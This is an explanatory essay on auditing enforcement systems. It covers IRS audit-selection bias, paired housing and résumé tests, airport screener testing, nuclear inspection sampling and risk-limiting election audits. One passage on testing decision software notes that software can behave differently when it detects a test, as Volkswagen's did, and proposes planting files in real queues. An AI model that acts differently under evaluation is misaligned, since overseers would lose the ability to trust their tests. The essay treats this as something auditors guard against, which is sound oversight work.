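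One argument for the existing target is its lower cost. Auditing an EITC claimant with substantial business income costs an average of $370 in staff time, compared with $23 for other claimants. Pursuing total unpaid tax would raise the cost of EITC audits nearly tenfold, so with a fixed staff the IRS would have to do fewer of them.

The extra revenue should still far exceed the cost. In the simulations that used predictions, each audit aimed at total unpaid tax found about $4,200 more, while the extra staff time would cost under $350. Some of the $4,200 would be lost to appeals and unpaid debts, but far too little to reverse the result. The simulations don't account for how taxpayers would change their behaviour if the IRS audited different people, so they are better evidence of who bears the burden under each target than of how much money the IRS would collect.

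Political priorities also influenced whom the IRS audited. In 1997 House Republicans and the Clinton administration agreed to keep funding the EITC in exchange for stricter enforcement. Federal budget officials have listed three refundable credits, including the EITC, as programs at high risk of improper payments. But Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize credit errors over other unpaid tax.

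### The agency's response

Six of the study's eight authors worked mainly outside the government, one worked at the IRS and one at the Treasury. The IRS supplied the data but had not reported the pattern the study found. Journalists and a researcher using county-level estimates had suspected such a pattern, but they did not have the individual tax records.

A first version of the study appeared in January 2023. In May, the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings also suggested higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. He added that the IRS would use estimates of race only to analyse past audits, never to choose whom to audit. By September, the IRS (2023) had confirmed the study's general findings through its own research. It announced that it would greatly reduce the number of mail audits focused on refundable credits, change how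 its risk scores used information about where children live, and try two other ways to select EITC returns. Werfel (2023), in *Prepared Remarks*, promised to publish the results of these trials.

Auditing fewer people would shrink the gap in audit rates between Black and other EITC claimants, but the ratio between those rates depends on how the software selects people. If the IRS halved its EITC audits and selected people the same way, the gap would fall from 1.96 to 0.98 percentage points, but Black claimants would still be 2.9 times as likely as other claimants to be audited.

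The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, followed up with *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). TIGTA found that the IRS had conducted fewer EITC audits and had developed and tested two new selection models, but did not yet have results. Two years after acknowledging the racial gap, the IRS had not decided how to measure its success in reducing it. TIGTA recommended that the IRS choose a measure and then monitor its progress.

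TIGTA also recommended in 2025 that the IRS use audit results to monitor and refine its selection models, and the IRS agreed, Accounting Today reported. That could help the models avoid audits of accurate returns. However, using only the results of ordinary audits would bring back the selective labels problem, so the IRS would also need to include random audits.

### Missing records in 2026

In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reported on five "high-impact" uses of AI that help the IRS choose which cases to work on. Federal rules require a written impact assessment for each such use, covering its purpose, the quality of its data and its possible effects. According to ExecutiveGov, two of the five had no documented assessment, and the IRS had assessed the other three under guidance that predated the current rules. Agencies had until April 2026 to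 comply and must stop using high-impact AI that does not meet the requirements.

Only one of the five had records of how staff had tested the quality of its data. IRS staff told TIGTA that they had tested the data for all five, but without records an auditor cannot confirm or repeat those checks. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* quoted TIGTA's warning that a lack of written procedures could lead to "inaccurate, biased, or unreliable AI outputs".

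The agency accepted both of TIGTA's recommendations. It said it had introduced standard data checks in July 2026 and would complete the impact assessments by November. Finding the racial gap required a comparison of audit rates, not just better paperwork. But an assessment that recorded what each model was designed to find, and whom it would select under another target, could have alerted the IRS before it sent out the letters.

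Staff cuts may also leave the IRS with less evidence for judging its software. New audits of individual returns fell by 30 per cent between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, according to CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025*. IRS officials told the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, that fewer audits would mean less data for training AI models. One official said the IRS might shelve a model that flags returns because the agency may no longer have the staff to audit them, according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says*.

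## Planted cases: housing testers and airport checkpoints

The IRS pays an examiner to check a tax return almost line by line to find out whether it is correct. A tester who plants a case already knows the right answer and can skip that step. Housing researchers have planted cases since the 1970s, and airports test screeners with both images of weapons and physical objects.

### Two renters and one apartment

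The US Department of Housing and Urban Development has funded a nationwide paired test of landlords and estate agents about once a decade since 1977. For the fourth, Turner, Santos and colleagues (*Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012*, 2013) picked recently advertised homes at random and sent two trained testers to ask about each one. One tester was white and the other was Black, Hispanic or Asian. The two were the same sex and about the same age, and both claimed finances that clearly qualified them for the home. Each separately recorded what the agent said and showed them. The researchers ran more than 8,000 of these tests in 28 metropolitan areas.

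Agents rarely turned anyone away, but they offered minority testers fewer homes. They told Black renters of 11.4 per cent fewer homes than their white partners and showed them 4.2 per cent fewer. For Black buyers, the gaps were 17.0 and 17.7 per cent. In 1977, agents had often refused Black renters homes that were available to white ones. Being offered fewer homes is harder to detect than a refusal, because someone who hears about four apartments instead of five has no way to know that the agent left one out.

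A single test proves little. In one test, a white tester saw a two-bedroom apartment and received application forms for it and for a one-bedroom. Two hours later, the agent's office told the Hispanic tester that nothing was available. The office may have discriminated, or other people may have taken both apartments in the meantime.

Researchers therefore count how many tests favored each group. *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012* (Pitingolo and Ross, 2015) gives the figures for tests in which a white and a Black renter both met an agent.

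| Who heard about more homes? | Share of tests |
|---|---|
| Neither | 54.1% |
| The white tester | 27.5% |
| The Black tester | 18.5% |

The gross measure of unequal treatment is the 27.5 per cent of tests that favoured the white tester. The net measure subtracts the 18.5 per cent that favoured the Black tester, which leaves 9.0 points. The subtraction rests on two assumptions: that the 18.5 per cent is an estimate of luck, such as an agent's poor memory or an apartment that came free at lunchtime, and that luck helps white testers equally often.

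On that reading, luck accounts for about two-thirds of the tests in which the white tester did better and discrimination for the rest, but nobody can tell which tests are which. McCleskey likewise could not show that discrimination had caused his own death sentence.

The net measure can also be too low if some agents deliberately keep white people away from certain homes, because the subtraction then removes real discrimination along with chance differences. To check, researchers ran a pilot study in two places in 2002 with three testers, two of the same race. Differences between the two same-race testers could only come from chance, and the researchers found no sign that the net measure was too low.

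The tests also miss landlords who rely on word of mouth, because the studies sample from advertisements. In the 2000 study, a small extra sample covered neighbourhood advertisements. Sales agents who used these treated Black testers considerably worse than other sales agents did, but rental agents who used them did not. The tests stop before anyone applies for a lease or a mortgage. All the testers were clearly well qualified, and earlier research found more discrimination when testers posed as borderline applicants. Turner and colleagues conclude that their figures probably understate total discrimination.

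### Differences that testers cannot remove

The obvious objection to paired tests is that no two people differ only in race. One tester may be more confident or better dressed. Neumark's *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* reviews such criticisms by the economists Heckman and Siegelman. In one well-known set of job tests, trainers told the testers about "the pervasive problem of discrimination in the United States", and the testers might have behaved in ways that produced the result they expected.

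Audits that use written applications need no in-person tester. In the best-known experiment of this type, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago invented résumés that were identical except that half had white-sounding names and half had African-American-sounding ones. Employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50 per cent more often, according to *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019).

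Heckman and Siegelman raised a subtler objection that applies even to written applications. A résumé shows only part of a person's ability, and employers may believe that the hidden part varies more in one group than in another. Suppose hidden ability has the same average in groups A and B but varies twice as much in B, and an employer wants people whose total ability is above a certain level.

| Résumé | Chance that a group A applicant is above the bar | Chance that a group B applicant is above the bar |
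|---|---|---|
| Weak (one point below the bar) | 16% | 31% |
| Strong (one point above the bar) | 84% | 69% |

An applicant with a weak résumé needs unusually high hidden ability to qualify, which is more common in group B, while an applicant with a strong résumé only has to avoid unusually low hidden ability, which is rarer in group A. An employer who cared only about ability would therefore prefer B when the test uses weak résumés and A when it uses strong ones. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, concluded that such tests can find discrimination where there is none and miss it where it exists.

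Neumark's solution is to send résumés of varying quality. An extra qualification has a stronger effect on an applicant's chances in the group with less hidden variation. Comparing the effects in the two groups therefore shows how much their hidden variation differs, and the researcher can separate that difference from discrimination. The method assumes that employers value a qualification equally in both groups.

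The objection is less serious for enforcement, because an employer who treats identical résumés differently based on a belief about a racial group is breaking American law even if the motive is not prejudice. But a gap measured with one quality of résumé may shrink or reverse with another, so a test should use résumés of several qualities.

### Identifying a single employer

Most résumé experiments show that discrimination exists in a labour market, but not which companies are responsible. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters tried to identify those companies. They sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. At each company they chose up to 125 vacancies, all in different counties so that no single manager would account for the result. Most vacancies received four pairs of applications, each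 pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name.

Employers contacted 24 per cent of the applicants within 30 days, and Black names reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. At any one company, however, luck could easily produce a gap of that size. With 500 applications of each type and a contact rate of 24 per cent, the measured gap would typically be off by about 2.7 points if the outcomes were independent. Sending one application of each type to the same vacancy reduces this error but does not remove it.

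The researchers therefore limited the false discovery rate, the expected share of accusations that are wrong. With a 5 per cent limit, they could name 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants and expect at least 22 to be guilty. These 23 accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the contacts that Black applicants lost in the experiment. At least a fifth of the jobs at these companies showed discrimination. At a typical company, those jobs were in at least 25 counties, so a few bad managers could not explain the pattern.

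The other 85 companies may also have discriminated, since the data were consistent with all 108 favouring white names at least slightly. The method was much less able to identify sex discrimination. It identified one company that discriminated against men and none that discriminated against women, although treatment of the sexes varied widely between companies. Fewer companies seem to discriminate by sex than by race, and when discrimination is rarer, it takes stronger evidence to accuse any one company.

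Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) graded 97 of the companies in a second analysis of the experiment, *A Discrimination Report Card*. They counted ranking two companies in the wrong order as four times as bad as ranking them correctly was good, so two companies should get different grades only if the researchers are at least 80 per cent sure which is worse. This produced four grades. The five companies with the worst grade contacted white applicants 22 per cent more often than Black applicants, and the eleven with the best grade showed very little bias. About 5 per cent of all pairs would be in the wrong order.

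This accuracy depended partly on knowing each company's industry, which explains about half of the variation between companies. Without that information, the method produced three grades and put only two companies in the worst. A company can therefore get a bad grade partly because of how its competitors behave. Such estimates are a sensible basis for choosing whom to investigate, as *Audits as Evidence* (2019) proposed, but not a fair basis for a penalty.

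The legal value of the evidence is unclear. Neumark wrote that American courts allow organisations that run such tests to file claims based on them, while Kline and colleagues called the organisations' legal standing unresolved. Both cited the same 1996 guidance from the federal employment regulator. Kline and colleagues also doubted that the statistics alone would be enough to win a case, though investigators could use them to find companies where other evidence might exist.

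### Weapons that exist only on the screen

Airport security screeners know that they are being tested all the time, unlike employers who receive invented résumés. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4 per cent of bags. When a screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the software immediately shows whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score below a set level, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores.

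Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport between 2015 and 2019. They asked whether the screeners' scores were reliable, meaning that differences in score reflected real differences between screeners, and whether they predicted who would find a real weapon.

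Luck affects the scores because some planted items are much easier to see than others. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70 per cent of the variation in scores comes from real differences between people and 30 per cent from error. To measure it, the researchers split each screener's images into two halves and compared the two scores. A standard formula then predicts what happens with more images. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

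*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

If 100 images give a reliability of 0.7, then 200 give 0.82 and 400 give 0.90. The formula closely matched the airport's data.

| Reliability | Images needed per screener, first half-year | Images needed per screener, last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

About 100 images were enough for a reliability of 0.7 in the first two and a half years. That is suitable for comparing groups of screeners, for example to evaluate new equipment. Experts recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, for decisions about one person, such as compulsory retraining. Screeners saw an average of 345 images in six months, and in the last half-year none of them saw the 728 needed for a reliability of 0.9.

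The number needed rose because average scores rose to around 90 per cent, so good screeners' scores could differ only slightly. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the pictures, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. Each of the airport's two image libraries showed about 250 objects from four angles, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year. At 345 images every six months, a screener would have seen many of the objects more than once.

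Nearly 1,200 covert tests at the same airport checked whether the scores predicted real performance. People tried to carry real prohibited items through in their bags, and screeners found 79 per cent of them. A projection score one standard deviation above average raised a screener's odds of finding an item by nearly 50 per cent, which would raise a 79 per cent chance to about 85 per cent. The difficulty of the test mattered much more, as the odds of finding an item were about 88 per cent lower in the hardest category than in the easiest.

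The projection scores are therefore useful for ranking screeners, but they overstate how many weapons screeners would catch, since scores in the covert tests were lower. The scores also don't account for false positives, so a screener who reported every bag as suspicious would score 100 per cent. The software counted only the total number of rejected bags, many of which contained ordinary violations such as large bottles of liquid.

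### Why people miss rare things

Airports also project images because people overlook things they seldom see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in one artificial baggage-screening task, people missed four times as many targets when the share of bags containing one was reduced from 50 per cent to 1 per cent.

When nearly every bag is harmless, an ambiguous shape is probably harmless too, so people sensibly demand more evidence before they report it. This reduces false alarms but increases misses. People also decide more quickly that there is nothing to find, and eye-tracking studies described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* show that they look at fewer of the objects in each picture.

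The effect is worse for extremely rare items. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyzed millions of searches by players of a smartphone game about airport screening. The detection rate fell by about the same number of points with each tenfold drop in an item's frequency, and players did very badly with the rarest items.

Few remedies help people find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. Only one improved detection. It gave people short bursts of searches in which targets were common and they learned at once whether they were right, but it also produced more false alarms. In breast cancer screening, using planted cases did not lead to more cancers being found than having two people read each scan.

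Projected images appear throughout a screener's working life, in 2.9 per cent of bags at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, so the scores reflect screeners' normal alertness. An agency that planted cases only during an annual audit would measure alertness that fades when the audit ends.

The same effect could weaken human review of enforcement software. If the software is right 999 times in 1,000, errors are rare, and a reviewer who approves its decisions will probably miss many of them. A supervisor could add known errors to the reviewer's queue to measure how many the reviewer catches and to keep the reviewer looking.

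### Sixty-seven out of seventy

In early 2015, auditors from the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) tried to carry weapons and fake explosives through checkpoints at several American airports. They succeeded 67 times out of 70. Zenko notes in *How Not to Red Team* that the auditors had no special training, and that the public learned of the result only because somebody leaked it to ABC News.

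Seventy attempts is a small sample, but it was large enough to answer the main question, because a result this bad would have been very unlikely if screeners had been catching more than about 12 per cent of such attempts.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, also conducted its own covert tests. Local TSA staff organised them, using whoever was available to pose as passengers. Screeners did worse when outside contractors tested them at forty airports, and TSA officials concluded that the earlier pass rates had probably been too high.

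The main explanation was that screeners could identify the testers. At seven of ten airports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) contacted, officials had trouble finding testers whom screeners would not recognise. One small airport relied on new employees, National Guard members and staff from other federal agencies. Zenko adds that testers who feel loyal to the screeners may give themselves away unintentionally, and that some may warn a friend in advance.

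The TSA redesigned its tests in 2016. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), one TSA office, Inspection, hired statisticians, chose airports at random from different regions and size groups, and stopped sending testers back to the same airport too soon. It ran 280 tests of a single scenario, an assembled explosive device in a carry-on bag. A second office, Security Operations, ran far more tests but still used airport staff for many of them. GAO analysed about 12,000 covert tests from 2017, comparing the results of airport staff and headquarters staff on the same tests. GAO found that Security Operations could not ensure that its results were reliable.

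By law, a screener who fails a test cannot do that part of the job again until he or she has completed further training. The TSA has been much slower to correct its own weaknesses. GAO found in 2016 that airport security directors did not have to carry out the recommendations from covert tests, and that headquarters did not track whether they did. The TSA had by then created a formal process for fixing weaknesses, and Inspection submitted nine to it. By September 2018 the TSA had not formally resolved any of them, and in some cases it had taken up to seven months to decide which office was responsible.

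Retraining could not have fixed everything. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) reported weaknesses in the equipment and official procedures as well as in the screeners' work. The report's detection rates are classified, with good reason, since a published list of what gets through would help an attacker. But this also means passengers cannot judge whether the checkpoints have improved since 2015.

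### What a planted test needs

The airport and housing tests suggest five conditions for testing with planted cases. The people being tested must not be able to recognise a planted case. The cases must vary, so that nobody can pass by memorising them. Someone independent of the tested body should run the tests and report the results. There must be enough cases to separate skill from luck. Finally, someone with the power to fix a weakness must be obliged to respond.

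These conditions can conflict. Testing often enough to judge one screener fairly requires reusing pictures, and a good score means less as the pictures become familiar. Independence is also hard to combine with secrecy. TSA testers carry imitation bombs into public buildings, so both testing offices first notify the airport's security director and the local police, and anyone who knows about a test could reveal it.

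An agency can keep its testing methods secret and still be open about the results. For example, it could fix the weaknesses its tests revealed, then publish the overall detection rate and give the details only to legislators and auditors. The IRS similarly balanced secrecy and openness when it let outside researchers study its audit records.

### Failures nobody thought to plant

In March 2017 the TSA tightened its screening after intelligence agencies confirmed that terrorist groups could hide explosives in laptops and other electronic devices. A tester who had not heard of that method would have had no reason to plant such a device, and good scores on tests with guns in handbags would not have shown whether screeners could detect one.

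GAO criticised Security Operations for choosing its scenarios largely by professional judgment instead of using the TSA's annual threat assessment. Using the assessment would make the tests more realistic, but they would still cover only threats that somebody in government already knew about. Inspection said it generally did not spend its limited budget on testing weaknesses it already understood well, so its results do not show how safe the checkpoints are on average.

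Abuse aimed at a specific person is especially hard to detect with planted cases. A landlord who dislikes an ethnic group will probably mistreat a tester from that group, but an official who wants to harm a particular opponent will not be interested in an invented person. If testers created a fictional journalist to see whether officers searched for her without a reason, they would catch an officer who was hostile to journalists in general, but not one with a grudge against a real reporter.

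### Testing software with the same case

Kline and colleagues could send each vacancy only eight applications, and a housing tester can visit an agent only once without raising suspicion. But an auditor with access to a copy of decision-making software can submit one person's file, change a single feature such as the name, and submit it again hundreds of times.

If the software always gives the same answer to the same file, two runs are enough to show whether the name changed the decision. A language model may answer differently each time, because its output is usually partly random, so the auditor has to compare how often each answer appears. If a model recommends investigating a person in 30 per cent of runs under one name and 36 per cent under another, the auditor would need about 960 runs of each version to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. Repeating the test that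 many times would be impossible with a human official but may cost little with a model.

Repeated runs also solve the problem of gross and net measures. The auditor can submit the same file many times and directly measure how much the outcome varies by chance. Housing researchers needed three testers to do that.

The objection about hidden differences still applies. A name may suggest a person's age, income or neighbourhood as well as race, so an auditor who used only two names could mistake the effect of one of these for the effect of race. Kline and colleagues used 19 first names for each combination of race and sex. A model might also treat two groups differently only when the evidence in the file is weak, so an auditor would need many files as well as many runs of each one.

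Racial gaps varied little between the outside firms that supplied the companies' hiring websites, which suggests that the differences Kline and colleagues found between employers came mainly from the companies themselves, not their hiring software. The experiment took place around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, before employers could have used today's language models, so it provides no evidence about those models.

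Testing a copy of an agency's software may give unrealistic results. Software can behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's engine software did. The agency may also give the working system information that the copy lacks, such as notes from an earlier investigation. Auditors can reduce both risks by planting some files in the agency's ordinary queue, where the system and its operators handle them as real cases. They also need to repeat the tests after each update, because a new version may treat the same file differently.

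## Nuclear inspections and the chance that a sample finds rare or deliberate wrongdoing

Nuclear inspectors do not know in advance whether there is anything to find, unlike airport testers, who pack the imitation bomb themselves. A government may have removed nuclear material and replaced it with a dummy, and inspectors cannot measure everything.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member state promises not to make nuclear weapons, except the five that had exploded one before 1967. Each government that makes this promise declares what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare the declaration with what they find on site. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists ways a government could cheat, such as falsifying its records, leaving dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones, or borrowing material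 from another site for the length of a visit.

### How many containers to check

The agency plans its checks around the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The detection probability is the chance that inspectors would identify a particular event, such as the removal of one significant quantity. If inspectors check only a sample of items, they must pick at least one falsified item, and their instruments must show that it is false.

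Suppose a site has *N* containers, the operator has falsified *d* of them, and inspectors choose *n* at random. Each falsified container escapes the check with a chance of 1 − *n*/*N*. If the instruments never fail, the operator succeeds only if all *d* containers escape, and the chance of that is approximately

(1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*.

Let β be the chance of missing them all that the agency will accept. Setting the expression equal to β and solving for *n* gives

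*n* ≈ *N* × (1 − β^(1/*d*)).

With 1,000 containers, ten of them falsified, and β at 0.1, the inspectors need to check about 206. Each falsified container then has a 79 per cent chance of being missed, but the chance of missing all ten is only about 10 per cent. If the operator has falsified a single container, the inspectors need to check 900 to have a 90 per cent chance of including it.

| Falsified containers out of 1,000 | Checks for a 20% chance of detection | Checks for a 50% chance | Checks for a 90% chance |
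|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 500 | 900 |
| 5 | 44 | 130 | 370 |
| 10 | 23 | 67 | 206 |
| 100 | 3 | 7 | 23 |

The agency commonly uses these three detection levels. Its statisticians Krieger and Burr write in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the formula approximates an exact one. The difference is small here, since the exact calculation for ten dummies gives 205 checks.

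Inspectors don't know how many containers somebody has falsified, so they work out the smallest number that would yield a significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. If each container holds 800 grams, a government has to empty ten to get that much, and 206 checks are enough. If each holds 8 kilograms, it has to empty only one.

A government could also take 80 grams from each of 100 containers. Twenty-three random checks would probably include at least one of them, but only an accurate measurement would reveal that a tenth of the contents was missing. The agency therefore uses quick instruments on many items and its most precise methods on a few. The instruments matter as much as the sample size. If an instrument recognised a dummy only half the time, 900 checks would have a 45 per cent chance of finding a single dummy, instead of 90 per cent.

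### From containers to decisions

An auditor of enforcement decisions often faces the reverse problem. She has checked a random sample, found no errors, and wants to know how many there could still be. If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no wrong decisions is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A clean sample would therefore be unlikely if the true error rate were higher than 3/*n*.

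This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of more than 30 operations. They warned that a complication that did not occur in one series could still occur in the next.

An auditor who finds no errors in 3,000 decisions can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 0.1 per cent. In a system that makes 10 million decisions a day, that still allows up to 10,000 wrong decisions a day. To be equally confident that there is no more than one a day, she would need to check about 30 million decisions without finding an error, which is as many as the system makes in three days. If she recognises only half of the errors she sees, the limit from her original sample doubles to 20,000 a day.

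Inspectors of imported plants face the same difficulty. NAPPO, the plant-health body for North America, advises that sampling can never prove a pest is absent, only that infestation is below a specified level.

Sampling is far more likely to catch a common error than a single abuse. Suppose a system makes a million decisions and an auditor samples 1,000. If one decision in a thousand is wrong, the sample has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one error. If an official has misused the system once, to arrest an opponent, the sample has a 0.1 per cent chance of including that arrest. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, the auditor would have to review 900,000 decisions.

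Repeating the audit helps only if the abuse is also repeated. If the official repeated the abuse daily and the auditor took a new sample of 1,000 each day, the auditor would have a 31 per cent chance of drawing at least one abuse within a year, and it would take more than six years to reach 90 per cent. She would still have to recognise the arrest as an abuse.

### Where a deliberate wrongdoer cheats

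A cheating operator can choose where to put the dummies. The sampling formula still holds if the inspectors choose containers at random, because every container then has the same chance of being checked and the operator gains nothing by moving the dummies around. If the inspectors always measured the containers nearest the door, the operator would put the dummies at the back, and the detection probability would fall from 90 per cent to zero even with the same number of checks. Checking every fifth container gives good coverage of honest errors, but an operator who learned the starting point could avoid all the checks.

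The timing of a visit has to be unpredictable too. Under the standard agreement, inspectors give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine visit to a site with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere. The agreement also lets the agency make some routine visits without notice, at randomly chosen times. Inspectors can visit several sites at once to catch governments that borrow material from one site to cover shortages at another.

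At factories that make nuclear fuel, the operator can instead file figures almost in real time in what the IAEA calls a mailbox, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates. The operator therefore commits to the figures before learning that anyone will check them. Similarly, an agency that runs enforcement software should give the auditor a complete list of decisions before it learns which ones the auditor will examine, and the auditor should make the random draw.

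A cheat will also look for places where measurements are poor. Plants that process nuclear material as powder or liquid never account for every gram, because each measurement has some error. Suppose inspectors raise an alarm only at a shortfall that error alone would exceed 1 per cent of the time. If the error in a plant's accounts is typically 2 kilograms, they would detect the theft of 8 kilograms of plutonium about 95 per cent of the time. If the error is typically 8 kilograms, they would detect it only about 9 per cent of the time. Someone could hide the targeting of a few opponents in the same way, by adding them to a very long list of false alarms.

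Inspections can also deter cheating if the penalty is heavy enough. In a crude model, a wrongdoer weighs the gain, multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, against the penalty, multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, a penalty more than four times as large as the gain will deter them. If it is 0.1 per cent, the penalty must be about a thousand times as large. The IAEA describes deterrence as essentially impossible to quantify, though it expects deterrence to be stronger where detection is more likely. The model also fails when the gain would protect the wrongdoer from punishment, as it would for an official who uses the police to stay in power.

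### Checking the decisions that could do the most harm

Inspectors check nuclear material more often if it could be made into a weapon sooner. A government that already had the necessary factories and a tested design could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, while low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months.

An auditor can give more attention to the most harmful enforcement decisions in the same way. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day and reviewers can check 1,000.

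| Type of decision | Number a day | Checks if every decision has an equal chance | Checks if weighted by harm | Chance of a check when weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 100 | 0.1 on average | 100 | 100% |
| Frozen bank accounts | 9,900 | about 10 | 500 | 5% |
| Fines | 990,000 | 990 | 400 | 0.04% |

If every decision had the same chance of being sampled, reviewers would check no arrests on nine days out of ten. The weighted sample includes every arrest and makes any particular frozen account about fifty times as likely to be checked, with no extra staff.

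This leaves the auditor with weaker evidence about fines. Finding no errors in a sample of 990 fines would put the error rate below about 0.3 per cent, while finding none in 400 puts it only below 0.75 per cent. She also has to undo the weighting before she publishes an overall error rate, because each wrong fine in the sample represents 2,475 fines and each wrong arrest represents only itself.

An official who knows the weights may move the abuse to a lightly checked category. For example, he could have a newspaper editor fined thirty times instead of arrested. The auditor could respond by adding up the decisions against each person and checking people with unusually high totals. Every category should also have some chance of being checked, because a cheat could use an unchecked one without risk of being caught in the audit. Some insiders' abuses involve no decision that the auditor could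 weight, as when a police officer looks up a former partner in a database.

### Why an election audit needs so few ballots

Election auditors can check a tiny share of the ballots and still reach a firm conclusion, because they ask only whether the reported winner won. About fifteen American states require or authorise risk-limiting audits, according to *Doing More With Less* (Ek, Blom and colleagues, 2025). Auditors draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never get it, they count every ballot. The risk limit is the maximum chance that a wrong result goes uncorrected, for example 5 per cent.

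In the most efficient kind of audit, the scanning machines record how they read each ballot, and the auditors compare a sample of ballots with those records. Suppose a candidate wins by 20,000 votes out of a million. One misread ballot can change the lead by at most two votes, so the result is wrong only if the machines misread at least 10,000 ballots, or 1 per cent. If 300 randomly chosen ballots all match their records, the rule of three gives an error rate below 1 per cent, and the result stands. With ten million ballots and the same 2 per cent margin, the auditors would still need only 300.

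Real audits need somewhat more ballots than the rule of three suggests. For a one-point margin in Connecticut, where voters cast about 1.7 million ballots in 2024, the rule suggests 600. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) gives around 1,200, probably because a practical plan leaves room for a few harmless errors. Auditors would have to read about 1.5 million ballots to have a 90 per cent chance of finding one particular misread ballot.

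Auditors need still fewer ballots when the margin is wider. Stark (2023) calculated that they could confirm a presidential result in California with about 70 ballots at a 5 per cent risk limit, if the reported results were accurate and the auditors could match individual ballots to the machines' results. If they had to count whole batches instead, they would need about 26,700 ballots.

Auditors need a large sample when a small error could change the winner. Ek and colleagues describe an imaginary election with 60 ballots in which voters rank four candidates and the weakest drop out in turn. The winner leads by four votes in the final round, but altering one ballot would change the order in which candidates drop out and elect somebody else. Auditors would need to check 57 of the 60 ballots to have a 95 per cent chance of finding that one.

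A legislature could turn some enforcement questions into questions of this kind. For example, it could order an agency to suspend a camera program if more than 0.5 per cent of its fines were wrong. A random sample of 600 fines with no errors would show with 95 per cent confidence that the program had met the standard, whether it issued 100,000 fines or 10 million. But the audit would probably miss any particular wrongful fine, just as an election audit would probably miss a single misread ballot.

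The guarantee also depends on an accurate list of the ballots. Auditors need to know how many ballots are in each batch, and they can't rely on the machines' counts, since the machines are what they are checking. Fuller and colleagues point out that errors in this list about as large as the winning margin can invalidate the guarantee.

Fuller and colleagues found a further danger in a method of their own, in which auditors pick a paper ballot, read the number printed on it and look up the matching record. If a cheat printed the same number on several ballots, they would all lead to one record, and there could be other records with no matching ballot. These false records would count towards the result, but auditors would never see them. The researchers therefore added a test for repeated numbers.

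### Iraq and the material nobody declared

In 1991, nuclear inspectors learned that the list they worked from was incomplete. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. Inspectors regularly checked that material before the Gulf War and found no sign that any was missing. After the war, inspectors with much wider powers from the United Nations Security Council discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret program to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha itself and partly at sites it had never declared.

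Even if the inspectors had measured every declared item, they would have confirmed that the declaration was correct and missed the program, because the secret material was somewhere else. Their agreement with Iraq covered all the nuclear material in the country, including what the government had not declared. But the standard agreement limited inspectors on routine visits to particular points settled with the government in advance. To go further, they needed a special inspection, which required consulting the government.

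In 1993 the agency began Programme 93+2, which aimed to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. It led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol. A state that chooses to accept this extra agreement must give the agency more information, for example about its uranium mines, and let inspectors visit more places.

Inspectors also look for physical traces of undeclared work. They wipe walls and equipment with very clean cloths, and laboratories analyse any particles of uranium or plutonium the cloths pick up, which may be only a few thousandths of a millimetre across. If a particle of uranium is more enriched than anything the government has declared, inspectors have a reason to ask questions. To defeat this method, a government would have to remove almost every particle from a building, which is much harder than falsifying a ledger.

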